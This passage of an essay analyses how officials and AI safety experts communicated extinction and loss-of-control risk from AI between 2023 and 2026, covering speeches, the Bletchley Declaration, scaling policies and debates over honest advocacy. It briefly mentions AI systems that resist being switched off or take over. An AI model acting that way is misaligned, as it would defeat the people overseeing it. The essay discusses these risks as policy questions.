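By July, Blumenthal was himself warning of "potentially even human extinction" and of an AI system that resists being turned off, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted a licensing regime, outside testing, and an agency that would fund research on countermeasures to out-of-control AI. Yet he also told the hearing that "The dangers are not just extinction, but the loss of jobs", which puts the emphasis on job losses. He had added extinction to his list of dangers without changing the priority of the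 others. He also said that constituents had repeatedly told him AI was scary, and, unusually for a politician, he did not try to reassure them.

### Von der Leyen quotes the statement

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September, in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She introduced it by saying that Europeans should not underestimate "the very real threats". She added that AI was advancing faster than even its developers had anticipated, and that there was less and less time to guide it.

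Ursula von der Leyen then proposed three pillars for a global framework: guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The guardrails were the EU's AI Act, which she had promised before the extinction statement came out and which she described as "pro-innovation". For governance, she proposed a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to report on AI's risks and benefits. For innovation, less than a page after mentioning the risk of extinction, she announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models.

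In the same speech, von der Leyen described climate change in terms of a "boiling planet", wildfires in Greece and Spain, and the "chaos and carnage" of extreme weather. She could sound alarmed in front of that audience, even about a danger that few people expect to end the human race, so her calmer tone on AI was not simply her usual manner. But her listeners had watched those fires that summer. She had no comparable AI events to describe, and speakers without vivid examples tend to fall back on listing policy pillars.

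Bareis and colleagues make the opposite objection to her speech, citing it as evidence that an alarmist story is shaping policy. They reviewed 81 papers and found many of the claims bold but poorly supported. If they are right, her mistake was to quote the statement at all. But its effect on policy is hard to see in the three pillars she announced, since a commissioner who had never heard of the statement could have proposed them all.

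### Sunak and the loss of sleep

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, went further than either of them on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. He said early in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that it would be easy to talk about AI's opportunities, but that the right thing to do was to be honest about its dangers. "I won't hide them from you," he said. His government had published its analysis of the risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence services.

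He listed the risks in rising order: chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and child abuse, and finally the possibility, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He mentioned superintelligence and quoted the extinction statement. He then said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and that he did not want to be alarmist. He noted that some experts thought it would never happen, but said the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it did. Since the developers themselves were warning of it, he said, leaders had a responsibility to act.

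Sunak and von der Leyen both used the word "extinction" only when quoting experts, though Sunak spoke of loss of control in his own words. By quoting experts, a leader can put a frightening claim on the record while leaving the experts responsible for it.

Journalists described the same speech differently, and each account is fair to part of it. James Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested in the Spectator that "Dr Doom" would suit the prime minister. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over, and that experts thought Sunak focused too much on speculative catastrophes.

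The speech supports more than one reading of "not a risk to lose sleep over". Sunak may have meant that loss of control is improbable. That alone would not justify much calm, since even a 1% chance of everyone's death equals, on average, about 680,000 deaths in Britain. He may have meant that the danger is some years off, as "right now" suggests. Or he may have meant that worrying is the government's job. An ordinary citizen who lies awake thinking about superintelligence does nothing to prevent it, just as few people lose sleep over nuclear war although governments spend heavily to deter it. This last reading fits the rest of the passage best.

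A critic can accept that reading and still object to the promises that came next. Sunak told his audience that only the companies were testing the safety of AI, and that even they did not always fully understand what their models could become capable of. He argued against hurrying to regulate by asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The same ignorance was a reason not to promise safety, yet he offered the public "peace of mind" three times, twice adding that the government would keep them safe, and repeated the phrase the following week in his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He supported one of these offers by saying that Britain was developing the most advanced protections of any country, but this only compared Britain with other countries, none of which had much protection either.

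Sunak's defenders have plenty of evidence. He described the worst case to a national audience when he could have left it out. He had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, which he said was more than any other country had spent, and he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme. He invited China to the summit over the objections of people who wanted it excluded. He proposed an international expert panel, and the government later told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead its report on the state of the science. By Muehlhauser's test of behaviour, Sunak did far better than most of the researchers who had told Muehlhauser their estimates.

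The spending Sunak announced in the same speech suggests less concern than his words did. He promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers, together more than thirty times the taskforce's funding. Testing software costs much less than building machines, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in priority. Still, no one would guess from the figures alone that the taskforce was meant to help prevent the loss of human control.

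It is also unclear whether he professed the belief at all, since he called the risk most unlikely and gave no probability. Of the kinds of calm speaker described earlier, he most resembles the official who believes he has a duty not to frighten people, and he came close to saying so in his remark about alarmism. Such an official should be judged on whether not frightening people is a good policy.

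### Reassurance and the fear of panic

People who study risk communication have long doubted that officials should always speak calmly. Peter Sandman, an American consultant in the field, is known for the formula that risk equals hazard plus outrage. Hazard is the harm a thing is likely to do, and outrage is how much it upsets people. The two often don't match. An official may reasonably try to calm people who are very upset about a small hazard. But when people are indifferent to a large hazard, calming them makes matters worse, and the official should try to get their attention.

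Sandman and his co-author Jody Lanard also advised officials not to over-reassure people in a crisis. They thought officials did this because they confused fear with panic. Frightened people usually behave sensibly, and disaster sociologists have found real panic to be rare. If events contradict the reassurance, officials lose trust they will need later. Reassurance can fail even sooner, because people who are ambivalent about a danger tend to lean towards whichever side the official neglects. Sandman and Lanard therefore advised putting the good news in a subordinate clause and the bad news in the main one, as in "although we have seen no new cases this week, the outbreak is not over".

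Britain had learned the danger of official reassurance from mad cow disease. In 1990, during the epidemic, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. Six years later the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Lord Phillips's public inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, since they believed the risk was remote. But it also found that they had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction, and that their campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

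Sunak's speech is mixed by these standards. He said that however uncertain and unlikely the risks were, the consequences would be incredibly serious, which puts the warning in the main clause as Sandman and Lanard would want. He also admitted uncertainty and reported disagreement among experts. His line about losing sleep put the reassurance in the main clause, but he hedged it with "right now". His promise to keep people safe is harder to defend, because a later accident could make it look foolish. He also did not suggest anything the public could do beyond trusting him.

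Experience with cattle disease and epidemics may not fully apply to AI. Ministers who reassured the public about beef later faced an inquiry. If people lost control of a superintelligence, there might be no inquiry, and officials would face consequences for false reassurance only if smaller accidents happened first. This gives officials less reason to be careful when reassuring the public, though it makes their care more important to everyone else.

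### Harris and the Bletchley Declaration

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, as the summit opened at Bletchley Park. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks* (2023) quotes her on AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons that could endanger "the lives of millions". She said people often called these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger humanity's existence.

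She then applied the word "existential" more widely. Her examples included elderly people who lose healthcare because of a faulty algorithm and women whose abusive partners threaten them with fake explicit photographs. If people cannot tell fact from fiction because of a flood of disinformation, she asked, "is that not existential for democracy?" (Reuters, 2023, second report).

Harris changed the meaning of "existential" twice. She first applied it to weapons that people might build with AI, which left out loss of control, and humanity could recover from a weapon that kills millions. She then applied it to things that could ruin a person's life or a country's politics, none of which are existential in Bostrom's sense. She was making a moral point about whose ruin counts, with more feeling than Sunak or von der Leyen had shown about extinction.

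Many people wanted to hear Harris's answer. A few weeks earlier, *AI Risks*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, had divided the debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, the last of whom see AI as a matter of national security. Schneier and Sanders sided largely with the reformers, who worry about biased policing and badly paid data workers, and they warned that apocalyptic talk could distract from such problems. To a reformer, someone who speaks gravely of superintelligence but drily of wrongful arrests is the one with the missing mood. But Harris's answer leaves no separate word for the extinction risk the Center for AI Safety had warned about. People who hear a health insurance decision called "existential" will reasonably take the word as emphasis.

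On the same day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a joint text. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". In a later passage, quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the governments acknowledge risks from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

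| 2023 | Gravest wording | How the speaker used it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | "loss of control of our civilization" | asked as a question |
| Center for AI Safety, May | "extinction" | stated directly |
| Von der Leyen, September | "extinction" | quoted from the experts |
| Sunak, October | humanity could "lose control of AI completely" | stated directly, with "extinction" in a quotation |
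| Harris, November | "the very existence of humanity" | said of cyberattacks and bioweapons, then widened |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | agreed by 28 countries and the EU |

In the Bletchley Declaration, "loss of control" had become "issues of control", and extinction was no longer mentioned. A reader of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the text did not go as far as mentioning AI takeover or everyone dying. The reader still gave the wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected, and thought the number and importance of the countries very good. That assessment seems about right. Hundreds of scientists could sign a fixed sentence because those who disliked it stayed away. Governments had to negotiate their text, and UK Government records show Brazil, France, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia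 among those endorsing it. A text that so many states accept is bound to be mild, so its mildness is almost no evidence of how worried any one of them was. The wording does affect what later officials can cite, and after Bletchley they could cite an international agreement on catastrophe but none on extinction.

### The US Senate in 2024

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed forums on AI in 2023, and in May 2024 they published a roadmap for legislation. Its introduction lists the risks that had brought the senators together, beginning with the workforce and ending with "potential doomsday scenarios". In a line-by-line review of the roadmap, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and fears that it may cause human extinction, counted three forums on AI's ordinary benefits, three on its ordinary harms, and part of the last two on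 existential risk.

The senators' largest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation through emergency appropriations, where "emergency" refers to a budgetary procedure. On dangerous systems, the group encouraged companies to test their models in detail and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. It also encouraged the relevant Senate committees to consider rules based on a system's capabilities.

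Mowshowitz liked parts of this. He agreed with regulating by capability instead of by intended use, and he welcomed the money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does much of the government's safety work. He thought the section on extreme risks avoided mistakes and raised good questions. "But on the answers? They punt," he wrote. He also complained that the writers seemed to have qualified every sentence until nobody could object, and that they constantly encouraged others to consider things.

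Mowshowitz wanted the senators to say what companies must do and who would check. His complaint about technocratic language concerns vagueness, which can hide the lack of a decision, and has little to do with missing feeling.

A month earlier, in April 2024, four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, had sent Schumer's group an equally dry framework for the extreme risks of AI, but theirs proposed specific rules. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, chiefly the fear that terrorists or hostile states would use the most powerful models. Under the proposal, the government would oversee sales of large quantities of advanced chips, and developers would have to notify it when they trained such models and obtain a licence before releasing them. The framework gave several options for the body that would do this, including a new agency. It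 left out loss of control, which some readers consider the main danger. Yet its licensing rule would have constrained AI companies far more than anything von der Leyen, Sunak or Harris had announced while speaking of threats to humanity's existence.

In December the four of them, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill and called it the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

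## The argument that moderate policy language hides its authors' beliefs, 2023 to 2025

Politicians learn about the dangers of advanced AI mostly from experts. From 2023, some of the people most worried about AI blamed those experts for the mildness of the official response. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many experts believe that the danger is extreme.
2. They ask governments only for what seems politically feasible, such as rules on testing and reporting.
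3. Officials cannot judge the danger for themselves, so they infer it from the size of the request.
4. Officials therefore underestimate the danger, and strong measures go on looking infeasible.

Invented figures show how the third step works. Suppose 50 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another 50 put it at 30%. Of the unworried experts, 45 ask for a reporting rule because they think it is enough. Of the worried ones, 40 ask for the same rule because they think they will get nothing more. An official who assumes that experts ask for what they want would expect only 5 of the worried ones to ask for the rule. When he hears an expert ask for it, he puts the chance that she is worried at 10% and the chance of catastrophe at about 4%. If he knew that 40 of the worried experts ask for the rule, he would put those figures at 47% and about 15%.

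The official goes wrong only because the expert doesn't tell him her estimate and he doesn't know she trimmed her request. She could correct him by asking for more, or by asking for the same rule and saying how worried she is. Much of the dispute is about whether the second option is enough.

### Responsible scaling policies

In October 2023, Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour made the angriest version of the argument in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, and that without a stop there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. They claimed that many people in AI safety privately agreed, but thought a halt was infeasible and feared that if they called for one, nobody would listen to their more modest proposals. According to Leahy and Alfour,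 these people therefore chose their words tactically, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour's newest example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's published commitment to add safeguards as its models reach set levels of dangerous capability. The company tests its models for abilities such as helping people make biological weapons. It can continue training more capable models unless one reaches a set level before the promised safeguards are ready, in which case it must pause until they are.

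Leahy and Alfour complained that experts praised these policies loudly but kept quiet about their own wish for a halt. As a result, people told Leahy and Alfour that they were in a minority and that most of the AI safety community saw an acceptable way to continue. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that had proposed a version of the policies, called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

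They told experts who felt stuck in the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window". The idea is the same as in the smoke-room experiment, that each expert takes the others' moderation as a guide to what is reasonable. As a remedy, they imagined ARC and Open Philanthropy calling for a halt in a press release, safety staff at the AI companies repeating the call, and any company heads who agreed joining in.

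In the comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended ARC's phrase, arguing that calling something a pragmatic middle ground doesn't imply that there are no better options. Joe Collman replied that the phrase still loosely suggested that a pause was not sensible enough to need discussing. Greenblatt then agreed that ARC could have said its conclusion was not entirely obvious, though he did not think the omission was a huge error. Another reader listed other wording he found too soft, including a "safe zone" on an ARC graph and Anthropic's description of some accidents with very advanced models as "speculative". Collman was right about the phrase, because people who see a proposal placed between two extremes tend to assume that both are unreasonable, whether or not the writer argues for that.

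### What the accused believed

Leahy and Alfour said it would be easy to prove them wrong, since anyone who thought a saner world would stop could say so in public. Several people replied on LessWrong.

The post had called the silence of Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, the loudest. He answered that he had never hidden his views. He often said that catastrophic risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. The campaign against scaling policies supported his answer, because a truck run by a group called Control AI had been circling London's Parliament Square with a video in which he put the overall chance of doom at 50%. The group could show that figure only because he had been willing to state it. Control AI was itself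 anonymous until its website named a Conjecture employee as its director, even though the campaign was close to two men who were demanding openness.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he would press a button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years if he had one. But he thought scientists should publicly state the risk without having to endorse a pause. In his view, climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that climate change was a real danger, but it had done harm to pressure them to say that shrinking the economy would solve it.

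Greenblatt thought the post misdescribed the beliefs of the people it criticized. He put the chance of doom at roughly 35%, though he admitted he had not considered the number carefully, and he thought it could fall below 5% if a regulator required well-designed scaling policies. He also doubted that a ban on large training runs would achieve much while chips and algorithms kept improving. An effective pause would mean asking chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. Someone with these views who asks for scaling policies is asking for roughly what they think will work, so they hide very little of what they believe.

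These replies show a gap in the first step of the argument. An expert can believe the danger is extreme without believing a halt is the best response, so we cannot infer from the AI Impacts estimates of extinction risk alone how many researchers want a halt.

Some people who do want to stop are unsure what to say. Seth Herd, another reader, said the position he heard most often from serious people in the field was that humanity should shut AI development down but cannot, and that trying and failing might raise the odds of extinction. He agreed that they should be honest about this, but he doubted that public speakers, who get few words, should use most of them on a measure they expect to fail. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked whether it would be enough to say that "ideally, we'd stop all AI progress". One reader thought this wording too gentle because people don't think anyone can be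 blamed for falling short of an ideal, whereas the phrase "in a saner world" criticises what people are doing now.

### When leaving something out is a lie

Leahy and Alfour said that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever one's intentions. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and that he deceives nobody unless he misrepresents his preference for $20 elsewhere. Asking for the second-best policy is therefore compatible with honesty, but the example does not defend an expert who lets officials think that policy is all she wants.

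In a follow-up post, one of the pair broadened the definition of a lie to cover any communication, including omission and misdirection, that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. One critic had argued that omissions are not lies, because otherwise the courtroom oath would not need to ask for "the whole truth" as well as the truth. The post's writer thought this the worst reply he had received. The oath does seem to favour the writer's view, because a witness can easily mislead a jury with a selection of true statements.

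But his broad definition undermines the original accusation. Under it, people can lie by accident, and can even lie consistently while being as honest as they know how, because they repeat convenient arguments they learned from their group. The first post accused experts of cowardice and of lying for personal gain, and a definition that ignores motives cannot support charges about motives. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano at ARC, objected that once you accuse people of bad faith, you can no longer take their words at face value, so you should have very strong evidence first.

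Daniel Filan, another reader, offered a more useful test. If he takes an iron supplement once a week and doesn't mention it in a short conversation, people will wrongly assume that he takes none, but this is not the bad kind of lie because nobody expects him to bring it up. By the same reasoning, an omission about AI deceives people when they have good reason to expect the missing information. A witness at a hearing on the dangers of AI therefore probably owes her audience an account of her fears, but the writer of a technical paper on chip exports does not.

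Readers argued over whether Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, hid his beliefs about AI risk at a Senate hearing in 2023. Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI and when they might become a concern. The first two played down the possibility, and Matheny then said that he did not know. Some readers assumed that he was privately much more worried. One reader thought Peters had asked only about timing, but agreed, after Ben Pace went back over the hearing, that Matheny seemed to have avoided the subject of risk. Pace called this hiding, which he distinguished from lying. None of them could establish what Matheny believed, and his answer may have been sincere.

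Eli Tyre had broader evidence, though he too relied on impressions. While assessing a grant, he had talked to a number of people who worked on or near AI policy. He thought many of them said only things they believed but left out beliefs that would sound too extreme. For example, they argued for regulation on the grounds that AI might help people develop biological weapons, which did worry them, but they didn't mention their larger fears. Their listeners therefore got the wrong idea of what they feared most, even though each statement was sincere.

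### Karnofsky's compromise

Three days after Leahy and Alfour's post, Holden Karnofsky explained his view of a pause in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was one of the best-known supporters of scaling policies and had spent months helping to get companies to adopt them. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if people developed advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. He also thought there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years, and that the world could not prepare in time if that happened.

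Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on general improvements in AI, on building the most useful chips, and on research into better algorithms. The world might spend decades paused or moving forward in small steps. But he feared that campaigning for this would produce a partial pause. If governments banned large training runs while chips and algorithms improved, and the ban then ended, perhaps because people had decided that its supporters "cried wolf", progress could be extraordinarily fast. If the rules relied on companies' honesty, reckless companies would race ahead while cautious ones dropped out.

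He was unsure how bad a partial pause would be. He thought an American law against training models larger than the current ones would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. He thought a pause by executive order would probably be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

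Karnofsky supported scaling policies because people who disagreed with him could accept them. Someone who considers the danger far-fetched can agree to stop if tests reveal it, because they expect the tests never will. Companies could also try the policies and improve them, while laws might take years. Karnofsky acknowledged that governments might treat the policies as sufficient, and wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than companies' own rules. He also worried that people might mistake his lack of campaigning for opposition to a pause, which conceded part of Leahy and Alfour's point.

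His post had two weaknesses. He sought compromise only with people less worried than he was, and one reader objected that this was not a compromise because it offered nothing to those who were more worried. He was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He disclosed this at the top of the post, and a reader asked how far it explained his support for policies that let those companies continue. The financial interest is a fair reason to discount his support for those policies, but it makes his stated preference for a pause more credible, because a pause would go against that interest.

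Karnofsky's example shows that an expert can ask for moderate measures without hiding an extreme belief. He stated his belief calmly, with footnotes and many qualifications. But he wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers mostly knew the arguments already. An official who heard only that Karnofsky favoured scaling policies would have underestimated how worried he was, so a frank statement of belief has to reach the same people as the moderate request.

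### Whether Belrose was missing a mood

The phrase "missing mood" was also disputed that year. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that safety research had gone badly before 2020, when researchers had no general AI systems to study, and that a pause would bring back those conditions. She and Karnofsky both expected sudden progress when a pause ended, but she, unlike him, opposed even an effective worldwide pause, because the global government needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

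One commenter found her doubts about a pause plausible but detected a missing mood, because she did not seem conflicted and did not look for other ways to buy time. The commenter wanted to know whether she supported measures such as regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities, or companies keeping their research and models private. If she opposed them all, the commenter thought, her technical objections were probably not her real reasons for opposing a pause.

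Another commenter replied that people were stretching the concept too far. In this commenter's view, someone who thinks AI development will probably go well and that a pause could lead to catastrophe should strongly want to prevent a pause and be somewhat happy that one is unlikely. The commenter thought Belrose's essay fit that description, and also worried that such criticism could pressure people into taking a side on the substantive question. The first commenter replied that Belrose could have shown sympathy for supporters of a pause or noticed the irony of a natural safety idea doing harm, but conceded that "missing mood" was perhaps not quite the right concept.

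The commenter's criticism of Belrose fails because she had never professed the alarm that the commenter found missing. She put the existential risk from a technical failure to align AI at 1% to 2%, and the chance of tyranny if the world managed to enforce a pause at 30% to 40%. She may be badly wrong about both, but someone who believes these numbers should be more afraid of a successful pause than of AI.

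The charge would have made more sense against someone who thought the danger was high and time was short. One participant expected someone who wants more time but thinks a pause would backfire to have a mood like "If only we had more time!" Karnofsky expresses a similar regret in his post. A critic therefore needs to know both how likely a person thinks catastrophe is and what she thinks the proposed remedy would do.

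The commenter's questions about policy were more productive. Belrose said she liked both regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities and a proposal to make developers liable for certain accidents. She was inclined, with reservations, to let companies publish their models. The first commenter, who had also posted four comments on the substance, regretted that readers had voted the comment about mood to the top.

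### Soares on courage and SB 1047

Nate Soares returned to the complaint about moderate language in June 2025, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that people who work on AI policy should say what they believe, loudly and often, because listeners are good at picking up social cues. He thought listeners would treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if speakers seemed ashamed of it, and would be more likely to take it seriously if speakers presented it as an obvious and serious threat.

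Soares's chief example of timid language was SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares described the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. This undersells it, since it also required developers to be able to shut their models down and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. But the bill did not mention extinction, and the harms it named were on the scale of mass casualties or half a billion dollars in damage.

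Soares had advised the bill's drafters, some of whom were his friends, to be much more explicit about extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. After the veto, one of them concluded that this advice had been dead wrong because the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded the opposite. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who had said regulation would set America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who had said it would protect big technology companies from new competitors. Soares thought these remarks showed that politicians saw such rules as ordinary regulation of a young industry. He asked why the bill's supporters would request annual reports if they really believed everyone would die. He thought listeners notice such a mismatch and find it "fishy".

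He admitted that the episode could not settle his disagreement with his friend, since each could interpret it to fit his existing view. Cruz and Vance might also have opposed a blunter bill. They had good political reasons to talk about China and competition, regardless of what they understood about superintelligence.

Soares offered better evidence from a book he had written with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before publication, they sent it to about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said he had no time. People they knew only through remote connections also endorsed it at a high rate. Soares also reported that few of the celebrities they wrote to without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Even so, five out of seven is a good result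 for a book with that title, and it surprised the friend who had helped draft SB 1047. It shows that some respected people will publicly endorse a blunt warning. It is unknown whether they would have responded any less well to a milder book.

### Shlegeris's objections

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He agreed that people should state their concerns plainly and without shame, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when listeners don't find it obvious. They will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or is mistaken about how many people agree, and they will feel less free to ask for reasons. Shlegeris tries to signal which claims he expects to be harder to accept. He finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take our possessions.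 He knew how easy it is to make this mistake because a blogger had once criticised him for talking as if strange beliefs were obvious.

Soares answered that he did not want anyone to pretend that a claim was obvious. He suggested that worried people sound timid because they spend so much time arguing over whether the chance of doom is 25% or 90%. When an official asks, they express their uncertainty about the number and forget that they are confident of something simpler, that the race to superintelligence is reckless. Shlegeris was sceptical and said he did not know anyone who spoke timidly to officials for that kind of reason. Another participant guessed that such people mainly fear their views are unpalatable.

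One reader, who put the risk at about 25%, said he hesitated because a movement to stop AI could easily make things worse, which is a different reason from timidity. He compared it to the Iranian leftists who confidently said that the Shah's regime must end. They were right about the regime but wrong to assume that anything would be better. For him, "this should stop" would be less honest than a longer answer.

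The two sides also disagreed about SB 1047's chances. A critic in the thread argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares had no clear answer. As far as he could recall, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but to improve the public debate, though he warned that this might be hindsight. A drafter who wants a law next year and a campaigner who wants to change the public debate could therefore favor different wording and both be right.

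### Plain speech and visible distress

Soares and Muehlhauser both complain about people who believe in an extreme danger but sound moderate. Muehlhauser had looked for signs of distress, while Soares asks people to name what they think is the real problem. He explains in a footnote that by cowardice he means "the content, not the tone or demeanor". He suggests that one can politely state the belief to a senator, say that the senator need not agree, offer to discuss the reasons, and meanwhile cooperate on other matters. This fits his earlier advice against trying to feel as grim as the world is, since people can be plain or evasive in any mood.

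Soares approves of saying "The race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky" and then adding the opinion that humanity should not be running it. He disapproves when someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger says only that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make biological weapons. He also considers a sentence about "unlikely but extreme cases" cowardly, but only if the speaker thinks the danger is substantial. Sunak said something very similar in 2023, but he may well not have thought the danger was substantial.

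A reader noticed that the sentences Soares liked mostly began with "I", while those he disliked told listeners what "we can all agree" on or what deserved their attention. A sentence that begins with "I" leaves the listener free to disagree, which partly answers Shlegeris's objection.

Demeanour still matters to Soares, who also thinks that listeners copy the speaker's shame or confidence. But the demeanour he recommends is closer to a doctor giving a firm diagnosis than to a frightened patient. Someone who shows no fear can meet his standard, so it avoids most of the objections to judging sincerity by mood.

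### How strong the evidence is

Surveys support the claim that many experts think the danger is serious, but there is less evidence that these experts ask for less than they want. Karnofsky said he did so himself, Hubinger said he would press the button but did not want scientists to have to call for a pause, and Tyre had impressions from private conversations. Leahy and Alfour reported that "many" people had told them the same, but they named few, and at least one, Christiano, denied it. Nobody in these exchanges had systematically compared what experts say in private with what they tell officials.

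The claim that officials infer the danger from the size of the request is plausible but rests almost entirely on anecdote, and some of the anecdotes count against it. Soares once had dinner with an elected official and urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping humanity out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares tells the story to show that the guests could have spoken plainly without fear, and it supports that. But it also suggests that years of moderate policy language had not misled this official. Senator Blumenthal's misreading of Altman in 2023, by contrast, suggests that officials sometimes misunderstand even plain words the first time they hear them.

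Soares and his critics also disagreed about why Washington was becoming more open. Soares gave much of the credit to people who had spoken bluntly to members of Congress, while one critic thought the change came almost entirely from improvements in AI. Both happened in the same years, so stories about meetings can't establish how much each contributed. Experiments in which similar audiences see different messages can, at least in part.

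Even without that evidence, an expert making a moderate request can add a sentence saying how likely she thinks catastrophe is and what she would do if the choice were hers. If officials do judge the danger by what she asks for, the sentence corrects their impression. It would do more harm than good only if it made them stop listening to the rest of what she says.

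## The argument that alarm costs credibility, 2023 to 2026

People who prefer calm language about AI give several reasons, and they often run them together. People who warn of a disaster may lose credibility if it doesn't happen. Extreme language may provoke a backlash and turn AI risk into a partisan issue. Fear may lead to bad laws or distract from harm that AI is already doing. Finally, the danger may be smaller than the warnings suggest, in which case calm language is accurate. Someone who is terrified of AI could accept every reason except the last, and speak calmly because of them.

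### What a quiet decade shows

Karnofsky worried in 2023 that people might decide supporters of a pause had "cried wolf". The cry-wolf effect is the loss of trust in people when no disaster follows their warnings. It can hurt even those whose warnings were correct.

Suppose an expert correctly puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% a year. The chance of ten years without one is about 60% (0.95^10), so she will probably look wrong at the end of the decade even though her estimate was right. The cumulative chance of a catastrophe does not pass 50% until the fourteenth year.

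The quiet decade is still some evidence against her. Suppose a listener at first thought she was as likely to be right as a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% a year. The table shows how confident he should be ten years later that she was right, depending on the figure she gave.

| Yearly risk according to the warner | Chance of ten quiet years if she is right | Listener's confidence in her afterwards (from 50%) |
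|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% |
| 5% | 60% | 38% |
| 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten quiet years should therefore ruin the reputation of someone who said 50% but do only moderate damage to someone who said 5%. But listeners may not remember which number a forecaster gave. If a newspaper prints her 5% under a headline about the end of the world, its readers will remember a failed prediction. She can't prevent this entirely, but she can always state the period with the probability and say in advance that a quiet decade is the most likely outcome.

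Predictions that advanced AI is near make the problem more urgent. In 2016, it took a long argument to defend even a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Ten years later, some heads of AI companies were talking about one or two years. Two quiet years would do little to refute the claim that very powerful AI *could* arrive in two years, but many people will hear "will". If AI then takes fifteen years, the people who warned about it may have lost the public's trust by the time they need it. This is a problem with dates more than with tone, since someone can give a reckless date calmly.

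Warnings of extinction are also at a disadvantage because nobody would survive to credit a correct one. The warner's record can only contain years in which the disaster did not happen, so listeners who wait for someone with a history of correct extinction warnings will never find one. She can partly solve this by also predicting smaller things that should come first, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date. Yudkowsky asked the conference panel for predictions of this kind.

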